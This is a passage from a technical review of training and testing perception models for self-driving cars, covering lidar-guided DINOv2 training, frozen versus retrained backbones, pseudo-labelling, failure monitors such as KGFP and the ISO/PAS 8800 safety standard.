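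The first stage uses only data from clear days because DINOv2's features are unreliable in the dark. When Jo and colleagues included all conditions in that stage, the lidar network's mIoU at night fell from 48.0 to 42.8.

Lidar-guided training improved every size of DINOv2, both by day and at night. It can't restore what lidar doesn't measure, such as the colour of a traffic light, and a distant pedestrian may reflect only a few laser points. In simulated fog, it improved segmentation by only half a point, from 43.4 to 43.9.

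### Training signal, size and data

Increasing model size narrows the gap between night and clear-day scores but doesn't close it. The largest DINOv2 model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, and scores 9.9 points higher at night and 5.3 points higher on clear days. At night, it still scores far below the smallest model on clear days.

Training on more driving images barely improved DINOv2 when the training objective stayed the same. Jo and colleagues continued DINOv2's own training on nuScenes, which has 168,000 training images, including 20,000 at night and 32,800 in rain. The smallest model's score across all conditions rose from 49.2 to 49.4. With lidar-guided training on the same drives, it reached 51.9. Lidar adds information as well as changing the objective, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. nuScenes is also small compared with the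 142 million images in DINOv2's original training set, so the results don't show what a large amount of night footage would do.

The kind of pre-training also seems to matter more than size when the labelled data is synthetic. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) froze several backbones and trained a segmentation decoder on images from the video game GTA V. The table shows mIoU averaged over three sets of real street images.

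| Frozen backbone | Main kind of pre-training | Size | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matching images with text | Large | 52.9 |
| EVA02 | Masked prediction of CLIP-style features | Large | 58.9 |
| DINOv2 | Matching a teacher's features | Large | 65.5 |
| DINOv2 | Matching a teacher's features | Giant | 65.1 |
| InternVL-C | Vision part of a vision-language model | 6 billion parameters | 61.1 |

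At the same size, DINOv2 scores 12.6 points above CLIP. InternVL-C scores lower than DINOv2-Large despite being about twenty times larger. The models also differ in training data, so this comparison can't show how much of DINOv2's lead comes from its training signal and how much from its carefully selected images.

The comparison between masks in V-JEPA4A is the cleanest comparison of signals, because data and model size stay fixed. In a separate comparison of model sizes in V-JEPA4A, the larger backbone scored 58.9 mIoU on segmentation and the smaller one 64.6 after the same training. Lang and colleagues suggest that the larger backbone may need to train for longer.

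### Freezing the backbone or retraining it

After pre-training, engineers can use labelled data to train only new parts on top of a frozen backbone, train small parts added inside it, or retrain everything. Retraining everything often gives the best score on images like the labelled ones, but Kumar and co-authors showed in 2022 that it can do worse than training only a final layer when the test images differ from the labelled ones.

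The reason is easiest to follow in a linear model. Let the backbone be a matrix B and the final layer a vector h, so that the prediction for an image x is h·Bx. A training step on a labelled image changes B by an amount proportional to

error × h xᵀ.

If a pattern u appears in none of the labelled images, then xᵀu = 0 for every labelled image x, and training never changes Bu, the features that u produces. Training does change the features of the labelled images, and the final layer h changes to fit them, so h no longer suits the unchanged features of u. For example, if all the labelled images show daytime and u is found only at night, the model gets better by day and can get worse at night, even though the pre-trained backbone handled both.

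Most of the damage happens early, when h is still random and the errors are large. Kumar and co-authors therefore suggested training the final layer first and then the whole network. The errors are smaller by the time the backbone is trained, so it changes less. Real networks are not linear, and night images share many patterns with daytime ones, so the argument explains why the risk exists but not how large it is.

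Wang and colleagues give a direct measurement in driving. They trained the LTF planner with the same smaller version of DINOv3 in two ways:

| Backbone | Standard NAVSIM test | navdream, original images | navdream, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
| Retrained with the planner | 86.8 | 86.4 | 79.9 |

The retrained model does slightly better on the standard test, so a team that ran only that test would probably choose it. On altered images, however, it loses 6.5 points, while the frozen model loses 1.9. The models in both rows have the same size and pre-training, so the difference must come from the later training. LTF with its original backbone lost 8.5 points in the main test, so retraining removed much of the robustness gained from DINOv3.

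Freezing has a cost too, because a frozen backbone keeps its weaknesses and can't adapt to the task. Rein++ tries to avoid both problems by adding small trainable parts between the frozen layers. Each layer passes on its features f plus a correction:

next layer's input = f + Δf.

To compute the correction, the method keeps a short list of learned vectors, called tokens, for each layer. It measures how similar each patch is to each token,

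S = softmax(f Tᵀ / √c),

where T holds the tokens and c is the number of features per patch. Patches that resemble a token receive a correction based on it, so patches of road and patches of a cyclist can change in different ways. Softmax makes the similarities for each patch add up to 1, which would force some correction on every patch. The method therefore ignores the first token, and a patch that needs little change can put most of its weight there. A small network shared by all layers then computes the final Δf.

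The small parts that Rein++ trains amount to less than 1% of the backbone's parameters. With the largest DINOv2 model, Rein++ scored 6.4, 3.9 and 2.4 mIoU points higher than full retraining in three tests on unfamiliar street images. Wei, Ma and colleagues also report that it beat a fully frozen backbone across five families of pre-trained model. Because the original weights don't change, a team could store one backbone and a separate set of small parts for each kind of scene.

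The targets for further training seem to matter as much as the number of weights that change. Jo and colleagues updated all of DINOv2 in their second stage and improved it in every condition, but they had first trained the lidar network to match DINOv2's features. When they skipped that step and used a lidar network trained directly for segmentation, the smallest model's score fell from 49.2 to 32.2 mIoU.

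### Combining pre-training with pseudo-labels

Pre-training and pseudo-labelling can use the same unlabelled images. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested whether using both is better than using either alone on eight image-classification benchmarks, none of them from driving. They pre-trained a network with SwAV, a relative of contrastive learning, on unlabelled images from both the labelled setting and the new one. They then trained it for the task on labels and, using FixMatch, on pseudo-labels for the new setting.

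| Training | Average accuracy in a new setting | Average accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 48.9% | Not in this comparison |
| Pseudo-labels | 57.0% | Not in this comparison |
| Contrastive pre-training | 62.4% | 79.3% |
| Pre-training, then pseudo-labels | 67.6% | 80.1% |

Combining contrastive pre-training with pseudo-labels beats the better of the two methods by 5.2 points under a shift, but by less than a point without one. The pre-training also has to include unlabelled images from the new setting. When Garg and colleagues pre-trained only on images from the labelled setting and then added pseudo-labels, the average was about the same as with contrastive pre-training on both settings and no pseudo-labels.

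To explain this, they analyse a simple model with two kinds of feature. One predicts the label everywhere, while the other predicts it perfectly in the labelled setting but is random noise in the new one. In driving, the first could be a pedestrian's shape and the second could be the bright pavement where all the pedestrians in the labelled footage happen to stand.

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The reliable feature has an average value of γy in both settings. The unreliable one consists of d numbers, all equal to y in the labelled setting and drawn at random with standard deviation σ in the new one. A classifier trained on the labels gives the reliable feature a weight proportional to γ and the unreliable one a weight proportional to √d. Its accuracy in the new setting is

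Φ(γ² / (σ√d)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Garg and colleagues use γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and d = 20. The reliable signal then contributes 0.25 to the score, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and accuracy is 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

Pseudo-labels from this classifier mostly follow the noise, so a student that trains on them relies even more on the bright pavement, and its accuracy stays close to 50%. If the reliable signal is strong enough (γ at least as large as σ), most pseudo-labels are right and the noise has no consistent relation to them. With repeated training, the classifier stops relying on the noise. The outcome again depends on how good the first classifier is.

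Contrastive pre-training improves that starting point. In the simple model, the alterations shrink every number in the image by a different random amount. Pre-training strengthens features that differ between images but stay similar between altered copies of the same image. In the new setting, the unreliable numbers vary independently, so random shrinking disturbs their combined value more. Pre-training therefore strengthens the reliable feature relative to the unreliable one, but doesn't remove the unreliable one, because those numbers still vary together in the labelled setting.

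This produces two useful features. The first mixes the reliable and unreliable signals, and the second is mostly reliable. A final layer trained on the original labels relies almost entirely on the first, since it works perfectly on the original data. But the classifier is now accurate enough in the new setting for pseudo-labels to help, and training on them moves weight to the second feature. Accuracy then approaches 100% in the simple model. When the setting doesn't change, the original labels already show which features work, so pseudo-labels have little to correct.

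Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They froze each backbone and trained a final layer with labels from the new setting to find the best accuracy its features allowed. Contrastive pre-training raised this best accuracy by about 14 points. Pseudo-labels barely changed it, but they brought the accuracy of a final layer trained on the original labels closer to it.

The simple model assumes that a given image has the same correct label in both settings and that the classes are equally common. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a dim shape is a post in one city but a person in another, or where one city has many more cyclists. It also keeps the pre-trained features fixed while training on pseudo-labels. When Garg and colleagues trained the whole network without strongly altering the images, it could memorise confident wrong pseudo-labels, and accuracy was more than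 ten points lower than with pre-training alone.

Like the patch-copying method tested on ACDC, Rein++ combines a pre-trained backbone with pseudo-labels on street scenes. It keeps the backbone frozen, so wrong pseudo-labels can't damage it. A model trained on GTA V images scored 71.9 mIoU on Cityscapes. Wei, Ma and colleagues added training on unlabelled Cityscapes images, using pseudo-labels from a moving-average teacher, and reached a best score of 78.2. Part of that gain may come from SAM2, a separate segmentation model that helped sharpen the outlines.

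## How can these failures be found by testing and monitoring?

Engineers can find many of these failures before a model reaches the road if they score difficult conditions separately and use test labels that don't come from the teacher model. A moving car has no labels to check against, so a monitor has to infer a missed detection from indirect signs. In a 2026 experiment on photographs of people, three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images did little better than chance at identifying misses. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's misses did much better, but mainly on familiar kinds of image.

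### A better average with more misses at night

Suppose a team adds unlabelled footage to its training data and tests the detector before and after on 10,000 objects. The figures are invented.

| | Share of objects | Recall before | Recall after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 760 | 475 |
| Night | 5% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 150 | 200 |
| All | 100% | 0.909 | 0.933 | 910 | 675 |

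Overall recall rises, although the detector misses a third more objects at night. The overall change is the sum of the changes in the two groups, weighted by their shares:

0.95 × 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0235.

With these weights, night recall could fall to 0.13 before the overall figure dropped. But if night objects made up more than 23% of the test set, the same two models would show an overall loss.

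Published results include similar cases. For example, performance dropped for cars on rainy city streets with Unbiased Teacher, and for distant pedestrians when GeoTeacher was added to ProficientTeacher.

Slice testing means scoring groups of objects separately, such as those seen at night. A slice has to be narrow enough that results for a common kind of object don't hide failures on a rarer one. If 450 of the 500 night objects are cars, recall at night is mostly recall for cars, so night-time pedestrians need their own slice. Each slice also needs a recall figure at the confidence threshold the car will use.

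### Test labels independent of the teacher

Having the teacher label the test set as well would save money, but the test would then miss any errors the student shares with the teacher. Suppose the test frames show 1,000 pedestrians and the teacher misses 100 of them. The student misses the same 100 and 20 more, so its true recall is 88%. But the teacher's labels include only 900 pedestrians, and the student finds 880 of those, so its measured recall is 97.8%.

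A test like this can also make a better student look worse. Suppose a second student finds 50 of the pedestrians the teacher missed, but misses the other 50 and 20 that the teacher found. Its true recall is 93%, but its measured recall is again 97.8%, and the test counts the 50 extra pedestrians as false alarms.

Human reviewers who start from the teacher's boxes may overlook people the teacher missed, so annotators should search the frames in at least part of the test set without seeing any predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a development process in which developers can access only the training data and independent testers check the model before deployment.

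### A fair comparison

To credit unlabelled footage with an improvement, a team needs to compare two models that differ only in that footage. The human labels, backbone, image alterations, length of training and tuning effort must be the same for both.

A weak supervised baseline can make the benefit of unlabelled data look larger than it is. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) cites two papers whose reported accuracies for ostensibly the same supervised model differ by up to 15%. Its experiments used a shared implementation and 1,000 tuning trials for the supervised baseline as well as the semi-supervised methods. Few teams could train a driving detector 1,000 times, but they can give the supervised and semi-supervised models the same number of tuning trials.

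*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) adds a comparison with transfer learning, where training starts from a model already trained on another dataset. It also warns against tuning on a validation set much larger than the labelled training set, because extensive tuning can overfit the validation set. If a team trains on 500 labelled frames and tunes on another 5,000, its results don't show how the method would perform with only 500 labels.

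One training run of each model is rarely enough. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation s, and the team trains each model k times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

s √(2/k).

In one of the mapping experiments by Lilja and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs of the same model was 0.7 mIoU points. The standard error of the difference between two models' mean scores is then about 1 point with one run of each model, and 0.44 points with five. A half-point gain would need about 16 runs of each model to reach two standard errors.

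The team should also choose its slices before it sees the results, because otherwise it can find a slice that supports almost any conclusion. If it checks 20 independent slices, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious change, the chance that at least one will show such a change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It also helps to agree in advance how much recall any slice may lose, for example no more than one point for pedestrians at night.

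### How many cases a slice needs

A slice of the test data with no misses may be too small to reveal them. If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 cases without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If there are any misses, it takes more cases to support the same bound.

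| Misses in the test | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Consecutive frames are not independent cases. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian in view for ten seconds appears in 100 frames, so 300 frames may show only three people. If frames of the same pedestrian have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented value), those 300 frames are worth about six independent cases under the design-effect formula.

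Misses are better counted per encounter, meaning one pedestrian on one drive. An encounter could count as a miss if the detector doesn't find the pedestrian in time for the car to brake comfortably. Encounters on the same street in the same weather may be related, so the test encounters should come from many places and days.

The number of test encounters needed grows quickly as slices get narrower. Three kinds of road user, day and night, three kinds of weather and three distance ranges make 54 slices. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% in every slice, a team would need over 16,000 encounters in total, with no misses.

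Finding a large failure takes few test objects. If a detector misses 40% of cyclists at night, it will miss about 12 of the first 30. Smaller differences take more. If night recall drops from 0.70 to 0.60 between two models, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points with 500 independent objects per model and more than 9 with 50, so a test with 500 would reveal the drop but one with 50 might not. Testing both models on the same objects usually makes the comparison more precise.

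### Looking for failures in unlabelled footage

Labelled test sets are small, so they contain few rare situations. Unlabelled footage contains many more, but engineers need a way to choose which frames to inspect. They can run two different models on the footage and inspect the frames where the models disagree.

*Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues, 2024) applies this to lidar. Its two models, called streams, both classify each laser point as part of a static or a moving object.

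The supervised stream learns from human labels. One network assigns each point a class, such as car or building, and another separates moving points from static ones. Combining their outputs distinguishes a parked car from a car in traffic.

The self-supervised stream learns motion without human labels. It removes the ground points, predicts where each remaining point will move by the next scan, and subtracts the movement of the car carrying the sensor. It then groups the points into objects and treats a group as moving if its points move consistently and faster than 4 km/h.

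If the streams disagree about a group of points, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can look at the scene to find out which. The method needs no labels for the footage it searches, although the supervised stream needed labels for training.

Bogdoll and colleagues tried this on 20,350 frames of ordinary driving in Karlsruhe, the city where the training data also came from. The streams agreed on about 95% of the points. When the researchers inspected the frames by hand, they found walking pedestrians and a moving cyclist that the supervised stream had labelled as static. That stream also made repeated mistakes at red lights and with cars parked directly ahead. The self-supervised stream had different weaknesses, such as labelling too many objects as moving when the car turned or crossed a speed bump. The inspection was qualitative, so it doesn't show what share of the disagreements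 came from errors by the supervised stream.

### The LidarCODA results

To measure performance, Bogdoll and colleagues built LidarCODA, a 1,412-frame dataset, by adding lidar labels to CODA, a collection of unusual objects from three driving datasets. Of all the laser points on which the streams disagreed, 13.2% belonged to a labelled anomaly (the precision). These disagreements covered 26.2% of the anomaly points (the recall). On the 71 frames from nuScenes, whose lidar produces far fewer points, recall was only 1%.

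The next table includes only points that both streams had labelled, so its scores are higher.

| Kind of anomaly | Objects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 16 | 44.1% | 37.3% |
| Cyclist | 22 | 58.3% | 49.5% |
| Vehicle | 736 | 48.3% | 41.0% |
| Animal | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic facility | 3,360 | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Obstruction | 125 | 34.0% | 22.9% |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 60.7% | 37.9% |

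These figures measure how well disagreement matches unusual objects, not how well it finds failures. If both streams correctly label an odd-looking barrier as static, they agree, and the barrier lowers recall. If the supervised stream gets an ordinary pedestrian wrong and the other stream doesn't, the disagreement lowers precision, even though it has found an error the engineers want to find. The low scores therefore don't show that the method misses most failures, and the better score for cyclists doesn't show that it finds half of them.

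The results for animals are especially weak evidence. If each animal counts as one independent case, detecting none of the five is consistent with a true detection rate of up to 45%.

### Errors that both models share

Checking where two models disagree can't reveal an object that both get wrong in the same way. Bogdoll and colleagues found two walking pedestrians that both models had labelled as static. They describe such cases as rare in their footage, but could find them only by inspecting frames where the models agreed.

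Comparing whether the two streams label points as static also misses some failures. If the supervised stream mistakes a standing pedestrian for a pole, both streams will still label the points static. Neither stream can detect a person the laser doesn't hit, and the self-supervised stream doesn't label objects more than 25 metres away.

Comparing a student with its own teacher works much less well, because the student was trained to match the teacher's outputs. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, the student misses 120, but the two models disagree on only 20 of those. If two models each missed 10% of pedestrians independently, disagreements would reveal 90% of either model's misses. Using different training data, sensors and architectures should make two models' misses more independent. But different models can still miss mostly the same objects, as the three open-vocabulary models tested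 by Klees and colleagues seem to.

Training on unlabelled footage can also teach a single model to mark its doubtful predictions. In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) give a segmentation model two altered versions of each unlabelled image. If a pixel gets the same class in both, training treats the prediction as probably correct. If the classes differ, training pushes the pixel's features away from those typical of any known class. In use, the model marks a pixel as uncertain when its features aren't similar enough to any class average.

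Williams and colleagues trained the model on Cityscapes labels and unlabelled footage from Britain, then measured how well its uncertainty separated correct pixels from wrong ones. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In London, the model scored 0.895 and the best alternative scored 0.755. In Scotland, the model scored 0.776 and the best alternative scored 0.735. Training first on the London footage raised the model's Scotland score to 0.859.

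Even with the better Scottish model, only 43% of all pixels were usable, meaning both correct and marked as certain. This was at the threshold that classified the most pixels correctly as reliable or unreliable. The method also makes the model more certain of any mistake that appears in both altered images, such as labelling a dark-clothed pedestrian as road.

### Unfamiliar images and missed people

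Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. A typical method records the features of the training images and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest recorded ones. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the method flags the image.

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three problems that such a detector might face. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within that domain but may have too few training examples. The model may also fail to learn a third sign that does appear in the training data. An image of this third sign can closely resemble the training images, so its distance from them gives little warning.

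The same applies to a pedestrian half hidden on an ordinary street. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested this on photographs containing people. They counted an image as unsafe if the detector YOLOv8 missed anyone in it, then compared their own monitor, KGFP, with three out-of-distribution methods (GRAM, ViM and KNN).

KGFP compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of a DINO backbone. Two small networks convert both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the lists similar when YOLOv8 found everyone in an image and different when it missed someone. In use, low similarity triggers an alarm.

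In the table, AUROC measures how well each method separates safe images from unsafe ones, where 50% is chance level. Recall is the share of people that YOLOv8 found, counting only images the monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of safe images on ordinary validation data. COCO-O contains unusual images, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

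| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary images | AUROC, COCO-O | Recall, ordinary images | Recall, COCO-O | Recall, COCO-O weather images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% | 66.1% |
| GRAM | 52.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% | 29.8% | 67.8% |
| ViM | 53.3% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 32.4% | 67.3% |
| KNN | 54.3% | 68.9% | 65.1% | 32.8% | 68.3% |
| KGFP | 92.9% | 80.3% | 84.5% | 34.2% | 71.4% |

On ordinary images, the three out-of-distribution methods perform close to chance. ViM and KNN do better on COCO-O, where unfamiliar images and missed people more often occur together. KGFP has an advantage because it trains on examples of misses, while the other three use only safe images. A simpler monitor that used DINO's features and the same labels reached a recall of 69.1% on ordinary images, so the labels alone don't explain KGFP's result.

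The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its results show 34.2% on COCO-O. COCO-O includes cartoons and tattoos, which matter little for driving, but YOLOv8 still missed almost three in ten people in the bad-weather images that KGFP accepted. KGFP raises recall on ordinary images by rejecting difficult ones. It doesn't change the detector's boxes, so the detector finds no more people than before, and the car still needs a safe response to the rejected images.

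Hybrid training complicates monitoring in two ways. First, if engineers fit an out-of-distribution detector to all the training footage, it will treat night drives as familiar even if nobody has labelled any night frames. If they fit it only to the human-labelled frames, it may raise an alarm on every night drive. Second, if they train a monitor like KGFP on the teacher's labels, images in which teacher and student both miss a person will count as safe, and the monitor will learn to accept those failures.

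Label errors can also weaken out-of-distribution detection. Hodge and colleagues cite a test of 20 methods in which unreliable labels clearly reduced performance, in ways that were hard to predict. Wrong pseudo-labels could cause the same problem.

### Runtime monitors and false alarms

A runtime monitor checks a model while it is in use. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they check the model's inputs, internal features or outputs. Input monitors can catch obvious problems, such as a badly corrupted image, but are worse at detecting subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Feature monitors give more information but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple but can miss confident wrong answers.

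Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Their overview lists 16 methods and describes only one as catching missed objects. That method examines the internal activations of lidar detectors, and worked better with early layers than with the final ones. Many of the others look for unfamiliar images or deliberate attacks, often on small image-classification datasets.

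Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested an output monitor in the driving simulator CARLA. The monitor applies a fixed rule that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector must report them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one run, glare hid a tracked pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the disappearance.

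The 94% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks because Yang and Wang defined a failure using the same rule that the monitor checks. The test therefore provides little evidence about failures outside the rule. The rate is also uncertain, since with only 31 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule for this case, but it uses the pedestrian's true class, which is available in a simulator but not on the road. A real car would need another source of information, such as a second sensor or model. An output monitor also has nothing to track if the detector never finds the pedestrian.

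The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run, or about one run in 28. (Their interval is two-sided, so it is slightly wider than the one-sided limit behind the figure of 300 cases.)

False alarms matter because most frames contain no dangerous miss. In another invented example, 100 of 10,000 frames contain a missed pedestrian, and a monitor has two possible settings.

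| Setting | Misses flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of misses, flags 5% of other frames | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Catches 50% of misses, flags 1% of other frames | 50 | 99 | 34% |

At ten frames per second, 10,000 frames last about 17 minutes. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be dangerous with either setting. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove only some of the false ones, because false alarms in neighbouring frames often have the same cause, and it would delay the response to a real miss.

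Williams and colleagues argue that a confident mistake is worse than an unnecessary warning, which mainly makes a robot inefficient. Yang and Wang point out that a false alarm can cause sudden braking on a clear highway. Which error matters more depends on how the car responds to an alarm, so it might slow slightly after a weak warning and stop only if several independent signs agree. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for a monitor, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate. Engineers can choose those numbers sensibly only if they know what the car will do after an alarm.

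Speed is another constraint. Yang and Wang's rule used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. KGFP has to run DINO alongside YOLOv8, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running it only on some frames to save computing time, though this could leave a pedestrian unchecked for a moment.

### Once the model is in use

More false alarms are acceptable when a monitor is used to select recordings for people to review later. With the more sensitive setting in the table, reviewers would inspect 575 of the 10,000 frames and find 80 with a missed pedestrian. If they chose 575 frames at random, they would find about six. Comparing two models is also useful for selecting recordings, even if the second model is too slow to run in the car.

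Out-of-distribution detection can also show that conditions are changing. If the share of unfamiliar frames rises over several weeks, the cars may have entered a new area, or a camera may be deteriorating. Hodge and colleagues recommend watching for slow changes like these as well as sudden ones. Tesla's degradation detection has a similar but narrower purpose, which is to recognise poor camera visibility.

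Rules that check the detector's output can catch detections that flicker or disappear. After a drive, engineers can also work backwards from a late detection. If the detector first found a pedestrian at 10 metres, they can check earlier frames to see whether the pedestrian was already visible at 40 metres. This finds misses that no monitor flagged at the time, but only for people the detector eventually found.

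A failure is most likely to go unnoticed when the detector never finds a person, the street looks familiar, and any second model makes the same mistake. If the car passes without a collision or hard braking, nothing in the recording draws attention to the miss. To find such cases, people have to search randomly chosen frames, including frames that no monitor flagged. Of these checks, only random sampling can also estimate how often the model misses people overall, because frames chosen by a monitor over-represent the failures it can detect.

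## What do safety standards require, and what have road investigations found?

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, requires developers to look for gaps in their datasets, but it leaves them to decide what evidence would justify training on pseudo-labels. In its investigation of Tesla, NHTSA has found crashes in which the driving software failed to detect in time that the cameras' view was impaired. In its documents, NHTSA does not attribute those failures to training on unlabelled data.

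### Faults, weak performance and AI

The standard that applies when a car misses a pedestrian depends on the cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip that corrupts the camera image or a programming error that shifts every bounding box. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but can't find pedestrians in glare. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both standards for AI.

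Pseudo-labelling can go wrong because of a fault in the development process, such as a script that applies the wrong confidence threshold, or because the teacher model performs too poorly, for example by missing cyclists at night. Either problem can leave the same cyclist without a pseudo-label, so engineers need to look for both.

A low risk rating under ISO 26262 doesn't rule out a hazard under ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers hands-free driving there.

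ISO 26262 rates such a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver can keep control. Here the injuries could be severe, but the situation is uncommon and a driver could normally cope, so the hazard gets none of the standard's four safety integrity levels (A to D). ISO 21448 still calls for an assessment of the remaining risk when the ratings for injury and control are the same. A team that stopped at the ISO 26262 rating could leave the perception model and its training data out of the safety analysis.

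Abbaspour and colleagues give one unwanted event per million kilometres as an example target for that remaining risk. A team would need about three million kilometres without an event to support this target, by the same reasoning that requires 300 cases without a miss to support a 1% miss rate. If the team then retrained the model on new pseudo-labels, it would have to justify applying the old result to the new model.

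### Does ISO/PAS 8800 cover semi-supervised learning?

Abbaspour and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. This is consistent with ISO's statement of scope, which covers machine learning in general and doesn't focus on the details of any specific method.

However, a method can be in scope without getting much specific guidance. The table of contents names only supervised learning, in the heading on deriving safety requirements. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 also lists a pattern for safety arguments about supervised learning. The draft mentions the teacher-student model, but in a part about the computer that will run the AI, next to a heading on optimising parameters. This suggests that the passage concerns distillation rather than pseudo-labels.

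Other standards mention semi-supervised learning explicitly. ISO/PAS 8800 takes most of its AI definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which has a section on semi-supervised learning. The British Standards Institution's general standard *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning* includes in its scope guidance on data quality for semi-supervised and unsupervised learning.

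The teacher is a borderline case under ISO/PAS 8800, which excludes the development of AI elements that aren't part of the vehicle and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A teacher that labels footage in a data centre seems to fit one or both of these descriptions. But its labels go into the training data of a model that runs in the car, and the requirements for datasets apply to that data. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models. A safety case that left the teacher out would therefore be hard to defend, although this is an inference from the scope and chapter headings.

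### What developers must do with their datasets

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for BSI, sets out the main requirements. Developers must plan the whole life of a dataset, from collection to maintenance, and allow for changes when problems appear while the car is in use. They must search the data for gaps that could make the AI break a safety requirement, identify the causes and specify countermeasures. They must also be able to trace how the dataset requirements relate to the AI's safety requirements.

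ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed rules on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Each project instead needs its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the system is safe enough. If a teacher model leaves 5% of pedestrians unlabelled, the developer has to argue that this is acceptable or that something else makes up for it.

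Conformity is also voluntary unless a law or contract demands it.

### BSI's traffic-sign example

Hawkins applies these requirements to a detector for traffic signs. The safety analysis starts from how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The detector must therefore find stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's planned path. Other requirements limit false detections and keep position error within 1.2 metres.

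If a team measures the 95% figure over all frames together, a detector can meet it while missing some signs completely. Suppose a test includes 1,000 stop signs, each visible in 40 frames. A detector that finds 950 of them in every frame and never finds the other 50 scores 95%, but the car would drive past one stop sign in twenty. Hawkins notes that the system's designers can specify how many frames each sign must be detected in, and a test should check that every sign meets that number.

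Hawkins then turns the three safety requirements into a single target, an mAP of at least 0.90, which must hold in rain, fog, glare and other difficult conditions. He says developers must justify this threshold against the original requirements.

The data comes from about 52,000 images taken in Germany, with 43 classes of sign. People label most of the images by hand after training, and reviewers check random samples for accurate boxes. The team removes signs that don't exist in Britain, where the car will drive, and combines several rare wildlife warnings into one class.

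One requirement is that the data include samples of every viable combination of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That gives 1,728 combinations, or more than 74,000 if each of the 43 sign classes needs its own set. Some combinations can't occur, but there are too few original images to cover all 74,000 even once. The team fills gaps with synthetic fog, rain and glare. Pseudo-labelled footage could supply real examples instead, but only if the teacher model can detect signs in those conditions.

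For the final check, people outside the development team create a separate dataset with extra images of extreme conditions. The chosen model keeps its mAP above 0.90 until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The example doesn't use pseudo-labels, but it starts from a network already trained for a truck's perception system. Hawkins has the team record and explain such choices in a development log.

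### Qualcomm's dataset checks

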